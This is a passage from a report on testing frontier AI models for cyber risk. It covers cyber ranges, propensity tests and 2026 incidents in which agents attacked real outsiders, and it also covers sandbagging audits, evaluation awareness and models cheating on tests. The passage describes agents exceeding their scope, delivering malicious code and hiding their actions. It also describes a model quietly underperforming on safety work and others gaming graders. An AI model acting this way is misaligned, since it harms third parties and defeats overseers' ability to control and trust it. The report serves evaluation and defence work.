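A test stops measuring progress once every leading model passes it. AISI's long puzzles and the original ExploitBench reached that point within months. Zero Energy did so the first time AISI used it. AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

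Ranges may keep turning out too easy because models improve while the ranges are being built. Zero Energy took five months to build. If models' time horizon, the length of task they can complete, doubles every 4.7 months, it slightly more than doubles in that time. A range that is just too hard for today's best model will probably be too easy when it opens. Designers have to aim well beyond current models and accept that the first models they test may all fail.

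A test that models always pass can still be useful if testers also record time and cost. Both Astra models passed Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as the other and cost 60% less. Lower costs matter for national security because an attacker can try more targets with the same money. Tests that the strongest models always pass are also useful for quick checks on unfinished models and on open-weight models that are still catching up.

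AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. According to Thesis9, this will measure the ability to break in separately from the ability to move around afterwards. Assessors need separate results because an organisation can strengthen its outer defences without improving its internal ones. AISI also expects to test other developers' models on the range. Until then, the test cannot show whether OpenAI's models are better at such attacks than Anthropic's or Google's.

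In May, AISI also promised ranges with active defences. These are expensive to build well, since the result depends on the defenders as much as on the model. If the defenders are human, AISI needs a team on duty for every run, and the team will get better at spotting the model over time. An AI defender can repeat the same exercise hundreds of times, but it may react differently from the people who protect a real grid. A sensible compromise is to use AI defenders for most runs and a real operator's security team for a few, so assessors can see how far the two differ.

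Another option is to keep using real software, as FrontierCyber does. New products and versions appear constantly, so testers are less likely to run out of targets. However, a successful run may reveal a dangerous flaw in software that people depend on, which testers must keep secret until the maker fixes it. Testers also can't run a model against a live power grid, so for critical functions governments will have to build copies of the equipment. Preferably, these would be connected to an office network as well defended as Zero Energy, so that a single test covers the whole path to an outage.

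Assessors also need to measure whether an agent can escape its test environment. AISI published SandboxEscapeBench for this purpose in March 2026, and an earlier test, RepliBench, measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself elsewhere. Testers should run such tests before they put a new model on a difficult range, so that they know how strong the range's containment has to be.

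## Finding out what a model does without being told

Cyber ranges test what a model can do when told to attack, but not how likely it is to take harmful steps without being told to. To measure that, testers give an agent an ordinary task, make a forbidden shortcut available and count how often the agent takes it. The real incidents of 2026 provide further evidence.

### How a propensity test works

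Suppose that a power company wants an agent to help maintain its computers. An assessor could test the agent as follows:

1. Give it a routine job on a simulated network, such as restoring a failed data feed from a substation.
2. Make the permitted route slow or impossible, for instance by requiring an approval that never arrives.
3. Leave a forbidden shortcut where the agent will come across it, such as an administrator's password in an old file. The instructions state that only engineers may use administrator accounts.
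4. Run the job several hundred times and record how far the agent goes each time, from finding the password to logging in with it.
5. Change one feature, such as the wording of the rule, and run the whole set again.

The result is the share of runs in which the agent took the shortcut. Even if that share is zero, the agent may still take the shortcut occasionally. An agent that takes it in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without taking it (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs can't rule out a rate just under 1%. If the company gives the agent 10,000 such jobs a year, that rate could mean almost 100 forbidden logins.

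Testers also can't tell the agent what they are looking for. If they ask for the forbidden act, they measure capability again, and if they warn against it too explicitly, they learn only how the agent behaves after a warning.

### AISI's supply-chain simulations

After its own incident in July, UK AISI built a propensity test around supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported the first results on 28 September, for GPT-6 Astra and two earlier OpenAI models.

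In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the model gets a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Agents on long jobs often work from such summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The agent can also reach software projects outside the challenge, which are not part of its task. The scenarios are simulated with Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic in which a second AI model writes the response to every command, so an attack can't reach anyone. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity.

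In UK AISI simulations, Astra carried out a full supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was run on a smaller set of tests. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a typical run, in which Astra chose an outside project, wrote malicious code for it and created fake identities to submit the code for human review. Sometimes Astra made harmless contributions first, or argued against accurate security reviews.

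*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to eight models. It divided an attack into stages: investigating an outside project, preparing an attack on it, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer and finally trying to deliver malicious code. The first two stages affect nobody outside the task. The table shows the share of runs that reached the delivery stage and, for runs that stopped earlier, the main reason the model gave in its written reasoning.

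| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
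| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but an assessor should not treat them alike. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to carry one out. A more skilled model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might well go further. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because the model reached its text limit before the test ended in 153 of its 200 runs.

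Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5 in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). But they also recognised much more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

### Why the rate depends on the scenario

A propensity rate describes a model in a particular situation, and small changes in the situation can change the rate a lot. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

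The replies an agent gets during a test can also affect what it does. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Constantin, Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. A supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of those attacks. But an agent working overnight may have no supervisor to ask, so the automated reply is still a reasonable test.

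Results from two laboratories differ even more. Anthropic built its own simulation of a hacking challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two laboratories counted somewhat different acts, but much of the gap is probably because an agent in Anthropic's task could only give up or break the rules.

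The rate at which a model shows a behaviour is of little use to an assessor without a description of the scenario. An assessor can fairly compare the rates of two models that faced the same scenarios. To predict behaviour in a power company, the assessor needs scenarios that resemble the company's work, including days when the permitted route fails and nobody answers.

### Tests for sabotage of safety research

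AI companies use models to help build the monitors and tests that are supposed to catch dangerous models. A model that did this work badly on purpose could weaken the safeguards on later models, including those a government relies on. UK AISI therefore tests whether models would sabotage safety research. It published an update on its methods on 27 April 2026, three days after a post on working out when and why models act against their users' intentions.

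Sabotage is harder to count than a break-in, because a model can commit it by doing less than it could. A model that writes a weak safety monitor may be sabotaging the work or may lack the skill. Evaluators can help distinguish the two by giving the model equally difficult tasks unrelated to safety. If it does well on those and badly on the safety tasks, lack of skill is probably not the reason.

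In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An open refusal would have been less serious, because the researchers would have known to give the work to someone else.

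### OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it said the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence was a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, about one for every 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. The flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read private messages and changing a script to get round a production safeguard. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

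So Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol in OpenAI's simulation and four to five times as often in AISI's. Both results can be correct because the tasks differed. OpenAI sampled everyday programming tasks, most of which have a permitted solution and few of which call for an attack. AISI chose hacking challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve. A model can become more reliable in ordinary work and still be more likely to break the rules when it is stuck, especially if it has become better at attacks.

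Each result has a weakness. In 89% of AISI's runs, Astra's written reasoning correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitors relied on that reasoning, they may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

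A government assessing threats to critical functions should give more weight to AISI's figures than to OpenAI's, because a single successful attack on a critical system could matter more than thousands of tasks in which a model behaves well. A company choosing a coding assistant could reasonably do the opposite. OpenAI's claim is too broad if it means that Astra stays within its scope on every task.

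### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents took actions against real outsiders that propensity tests only simulate. In most of the disclosed cases, someone asked the agent to solve a hacking challenge, and it targeted a system that was not part of the challenge.

| Incident | What the model was supposed to do | How it reached outsiders | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Complete an internal test | Broke out of an environment with no direct internet access | Agents ran code on 41 servers |
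| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Capture a flag in simulated networks | AISI had allowed internet access | None found |
| Four cases involving Claude | Capture a flag, with no internet access | Misconfiguration | Break-ins at several organisations, with records deleted at one |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Capture a flag, with no internet access | Misconfiguration | Break-in at one website |

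#### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July is the hardest of these cases to blame on a careless connection, because the agents had to break out first. In August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

By the time OpenAI released Astra, it had isolated its development systems more strictly and was monitoring everything its agents did internally, including their written reasoning. A new model also has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. These changes should make a repeat less likely. But the written reasoning is less useful to monitors if it leaves out more of what matters, as Astra's does.

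#### The AISI incident

AISI instructed its agents to act as security experts and capture a flag in three connected simulated networks. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The prompt did not explain how they could use the internet, which AISI had left open so they could download tools.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. When people publicly questioned its malicious contribution to a software project, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. For one of them, it used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

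AISI discovered all this on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm, and that no technical barrier was in place.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and changed how it runs them, with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume. AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how its tests are designed. It had also promised to check that each task has a permitted solution, which would remove one known cause of rule-breaking.

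#### Claude in misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and later found a fourth. Each involved a different model, and together they consisted of seven runs lasting about 10 to 34 hours. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
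- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
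- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The attacks did not lead anyone to stop these runs. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth dated from January, and the company found it in August. Such a delay would matter greatly if an agent had been quietly altering payment records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

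Anthropic has since added more monitoring, hardened its test environments and set conditions for outside partners that test models without safeguards. It says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

Irregular, the company that tested Astra's hacking skills, had a similar failure while testing OpenAI's models. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, and a model broke into the real site by exploiting a basic weakness. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and later reported that models from other developers had caused related incidents in the same test environment.

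#### Later disclosures

In August, Meta also disclosed a problem with an outside test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In September, Google said one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems, and OpenAI published notices about two further incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had acted on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. In one instance, it filed visa applications with the State Department. Some cases arose in the company's own use of the model rather than in tests. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

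These acts did much less damage than the July break-ins, but they may be more relevant to everyday use. An agent that bypasses a website's restriction to finish an errand could also bypass restrictions on a utility's network.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes hours, but only if a person or an automated system detects the attack first.

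The September case also happened before any release, which is another reason to test models during development. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

### Replaying the AISI incident

During the July attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were simulated. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

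With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, which never attacked. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

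Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. The researchers catalogued 15 types of invalid argument. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited the year, 2026, as evidence, although the year was correct. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". The term seems a fair description of the pattern, since random mistakes would have supported both conclusions, but it doesn't establish the cause.

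During the original attack in July, the model's own summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral ones before their experiments. Each new stretch of work therefore began from notes that already described real people as fictional, which makes the attack a little easier to understand. An agent's summary can make a guess look like a fact, so anyone monitoring a long job should check the summaries as well as the actions.

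Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's findings. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its model's behaviour as severe.

The cause remains in dispute. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which did have access, investigated its own incidents and found examples of biased reasoning during training. These did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against training having directly rewarded such reasoning. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the problem.

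### Faulty set-up or dangerous tendency

The incidents can be read as mainly set-up errors. People gave the agents hacking tasks, switched off the filters and left the internet connected, in several cases by mistake. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. Many of the models wrote that they were in a simulation, and some had reason to because the prompt had told them so. In July, Anthropic took roughly this view of its own incidents, describing them as closer to operational failures.

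The experiments with clearer instructions support this reading. Astra attacked much less often when AISI spelled out the scope, and Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Fixing the set-up would evidently prevent many incidents.

Anthropic has since withdrawn its July interpretation because the evidence did not fit an honest mistake. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual results the model had seen during the incident, without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Mythos 5 had several times responded to such signs by noting that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

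On the other reading, a model that works around restrictions is dangerous whatever it believes, because the owner of a hacked server suffers the same loss even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Confusion about simulations also occurs outside tests. OpenAI found signs of it in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Real networks contain training copies, spare machines and oddly named accounts, and an agent could cite any of these as a sign that nothing is at stake.

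However, an assessor who took this reading too far would condemn a model for attacking a target it had correctly identified as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. An assessor can be more precise by sorting the runs by what the model wrote about the target in its reasoning. Attacks on targets the model described as real are the most serious. Attacks on targets it described as simulated deserve less weight if it had good grounds for that conclusion and more if it ignored evidence against it. The sorting won't be exact, because written reasoning can be incomplete, but it lets the assessor count the two kinds of attack separately.

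For a national security finding, the second reading is the better guide. A government can't ensure that every agent always has a clear prompt and a correctly configured network, so it needs to know what the agent does when either is missing. The first reading is more useful for choosing remedies, since an organisation can correct its network settings today but can't retrain somebody else's model.

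### No sign of aims beyond the task

None of the published evidence shows a model trying to disable a state function for ends of its own. Anthropic found that in all four of its cases Claude was trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and that in some it tried to stop. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents. The AISI incident involved both, but the agent was still trying to capture its flag, and AISI called its deception a by-product of pursuing the task.

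The incidents are also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because most happened in hacking tests with the safeguards off. There were four cases in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them probably had no chance to attack an outsider. The number of real opportunities to do so is unknown.

However, an agent could damage a critical function without having aims of its own. Suppose a grid operator asks an agent to restore a control server before the evening peak, and the agent bypasses a safety lock because it is in the way. That could cause an outage. The published incidents make this kind of accident more plausible, but none of them involved industrial equipment, and AISI's supply-chain scenarios don't test for it. A government could start with a test like the one for the power company, using copies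 of its own control systems, and include runs in which the only quick way to finish the job is to switch off a protection.

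## Why tests before release can mislead

A test score depends on the testing method as well as the model. Testers can make a model look weaker than it is by stopping it too soon, or stronger by testing it on a network that nobody defends. An assessor who knows these sources of error can correct for many of them, or at least say whether a score is probably too high or too low.

### Weak elicitation

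Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training and computing budget. Suppose an agent can type commands but can't keep notes. It may fail at a long attack because it loses track of what it has already tried, when a simple notes file would have let it succeed.

In a British trial, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to look for flaws in government code, and the set-up made a large difference to the results. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, concluded that many leading models performed comparably at this work when people designed the task well. A government that tests only the newest model, with basic tools, could therefore miss what an older model can already do with better tools.

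An assessor can often spot weak elicitation by reading the records of failed runs. The model may have failed because a tool crashed, or it may have avoided the task without openly refusing. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI found some of these "soft refusals" in its own past tests. It is also a warning sign if a developer gets a much higher score than the government on the same test.

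The remedy is to change the set-up and see whether the score rises. In November 2024, AISI offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. In 2025 it published a protocol for experiments that change the set-up. Paying outsiders to beat the official score is a good idea for any government, because attackers will also be trying to beat it.

### Capped computing budgets

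Testers usually limit the number of tokens an agent can use on each task. An agent uses tokens for every command, result and piece of reasoning, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The attempt then counts as a failure, even if the agent was making progress.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study with Irregular in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

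Each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rates by roughly the same amount:

success rate ≈ starting rate + gain per doubling × log₂(budget ÷ starting budget)

In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds roughly 5.4 percentage points. If a government set its threshold at 20%, this model would appear safe in any test capped below about 14 million tokens.

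AISI's *More compute, more capability* later applied the same idea to time horizons. The best models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which means a horizon that doubled every four months on the smaller budget would double every two and a half months on the larger one. AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests with the smaller budget, so it probably understates how fast the danger from a well-funded attacker is growing.

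To check whether a cap on the token budget has understated a model's ability, an assessor can plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the cap, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens.

The simplest correction is to raise the token limit until the success rate stops rising. Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This usually falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible guide to what a criminal would spend, but a hostile state might pay far more for one success, so a national security test should use a larger budget.

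Testers can afford larger token budgets for most tasks. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. But larger budgets don't always help. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit. Checking whether a change to an unfamiliar substation would cut the power may be harder, so extra tokens might help less at that stage of an attack.

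### Limited time and later improvements

A government with 30 days or less may not finish the tests it planned. A dozen typical runs of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range, one after another, would take three weeks. Testers can run them at the same time if they prepare enough copies of the range in advance. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. If time still runs out, the assessor should list the tests that nobody ran, because readers may otherwise assume that the model passed them.

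People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. In the British code trial, teams met weekly and built on whatever had worked best. One team arranged six agents in a line, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. One agent downgraded a supposed flaw after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A test of a single agent would have missed this benefit, so testers should also try groups of agents.

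Further training can also add abilities. If the developer allows it, testers can estimate how much by training a copy of the model on examples of attacks. They should be particularly careful when a developer claims to have made a model safe by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method worked well for open-weight protein models, but that later fine-tuning might undo its effect. The same could be true of leaving out material on hacking, although AISI's study did not cover that.

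### Sandbagging

Developers can accidentally cause sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, if they try to remove a dangerous ability but only train the model to hide it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether testers could catch such a model. One team at AISI prepared five models and trained two to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give any of the models distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. A second team then tried to identify the sandbagging models.

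After 160 person-hours, the second team had judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, still slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

The researchers tried ten detection methods during and after the game. Those that examine the model's internal activity include probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception.

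| Access the method needs | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Reading transcripts, special prompts, user personas | Largely failed |
| Its internal activity | Deception probes, sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders (which split the activity into simpler features), fuzzing (which adds random noise) | Promising, but easily confused |
| Permission to train it | Correct examples from the same test, examples from a different test, training against refusals | Examples from the same test restored full ability; the other two methods were unreliable |

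Reading the sandbaggers' output failed to expose them because the first team had trained them to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Training worked much better, because a single correct example from the test was enough to restore each sandbagger's full ability.

Showing a model the example is more useful for revealing its abilities than for detecting whether it had hidden them, because the example sometimes improved the honest models' scores too. An assessor who wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its first score was low. The improvement in honest models also suggests that the original tests had elicited their abilities poorly.

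However, AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers don't always get permission to train a model. Writing a perfect example of a 15-hour attack on a network is also much harder than writing a perfect answer to a test question. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to respond to a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags for another reason. Their results come from only ten models, including five in a practice game.

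AISI has also checked its past test runs for sandbagging and found none, according to *White Box Control at UK AISI*. But it was looking for overt signs, and the auditing game showed that a sandbagging model may not leave any. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research, which makes the concern less hypothetical. A government assessing a model for national security therefore has good reason to negotiate for permission to train it, even if the developer has to do the training under government supervision.

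### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. AISI put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and told it to find out as much as possible about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name from a username in the network settings. It also obtained a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, used it to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research, and then concluded that it was in a test.

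AISI tried to remove the clues, but the agent kept finding others. When AISI set up a proxy to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed the proxy and found AISI's name in security certificates. Removing everything may not help either, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test. Since AISI had told the agent to investigate, the experiment shows what an agent can discover, but not how often one would look without being asked.

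A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of propensity than for tests of capability. Propensity tests are meant to show what the model does when it believes the consequences are real, so this awareness can spoil the result. In a capability test, testers can tell the model that it is taking part in an authorised exercise, and knowing this will lower its score only if it deliberately underperforms.

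Assessors can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. A better check is to run the same task with and without an obvious clue that it is a test. If the model behaves the same way both times, its awareness of being tested probably matters less. If it behaves much better with the clue, assessors should rely more on records of the model in real use.

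### Tests that are easier than a real attack

A simulated network without defenders can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tested an AI attacker on three increasingly realistic kinds of simulated network and found that networks that do not react offer AI attackers less and less resistance. When the researchers added AI defenders, attackers succeeded significantly less often.

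Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The company promotes its own defence software, so other testers should repeat the experiment. Even on its figures, attackers succeeded against some defended networks more than half the time. An assessor should ask for results from the same cyber range with and without defenders, to measure how much protection the defenders give.

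Switching off safeguards or giving a model a head start also raises its score, so the assessor has to consider which attackers the result applies to. A score without safeguards overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and a score from a test that starts inside the network, as on Zero Energy, overstates what an attacker who still has to break in could do with it. If a model always takes over a network from inside but gets inside only one time in ten, its chance of completing the whole attack is 10%, so a headline figure of 100% would be badly misleading.

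A model may also have read about a flaw, or even the solution to a puzzle, during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. An assessor can look for this by comparing results on old and new flaws, as with GPT-6 Astra's two ExploitBench scores. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping their tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do, and by using flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

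### Cheating that counts as success

A model can get credit for an attack it did not carry out, for example by finding the answer online or taking it from the software that marks the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found in July 2026 that every model it checked attempted something of this kind unprompted.

AISI used another AI model to read the runs and flag cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates are probably underestimates, since the monitoring model may have missed some cases.

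Most of these attempts may not have affected a score. AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published results, and it knows of no successful cheating that inflated those results. One model went well beyond looking up an answer. Given a task that was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

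Asking the model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to monitor what the model does and keep the test answers out of its reach.

A model that cheats on a test can make the result almost useless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. In one task, the model's draft submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. The estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

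| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable but may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. In a hacking test, some kinds of cheating, such as breaking into the marking system, are also evidence of hacking ability. The assessor should report such a break-in separately from the score.

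### Trials on real government systems

Simulations leave out so much that governments have begun to test models on their own software. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's technology department, ran its code trial as weekly hackathons over a month. The teams made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most serious flaws could have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run commands on a government computer.

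One flaw was in the automated software that helped maintain an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the software would run part of the comment as a command. The attacker might then have been able to steal access tokens and use them to alter the service's code. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the teams saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws they had found.

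Nobody had planted these flaws for the models to find, so the trial is better evidence than a puzzle score that models can find flaws that matter. However, it involved much more human work than a typical test. Models suggested possible flaws faster than people could check them, and other defences already covered some of the flaws. In one team, a person checked every line of the results. The number of findings is therefore a poor measure of how many successful attacks a model could carry out alone.

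The teams searched published code, with no live system to attack and no security staff to avoid. An assessor can therefore learn about finding weaknesses from the trial, but very little about using them to cause an outage. A second phase will include code the government has not published.

AISI used models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems and found real ones. The methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. In December, The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026) reported that the government's use of AI had identified 1,300 vulnerabilities across 18 departments. To judge what that means for a critical function, an assessor would need to know how many an attacker could reach and what each would let the attacker do.

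### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

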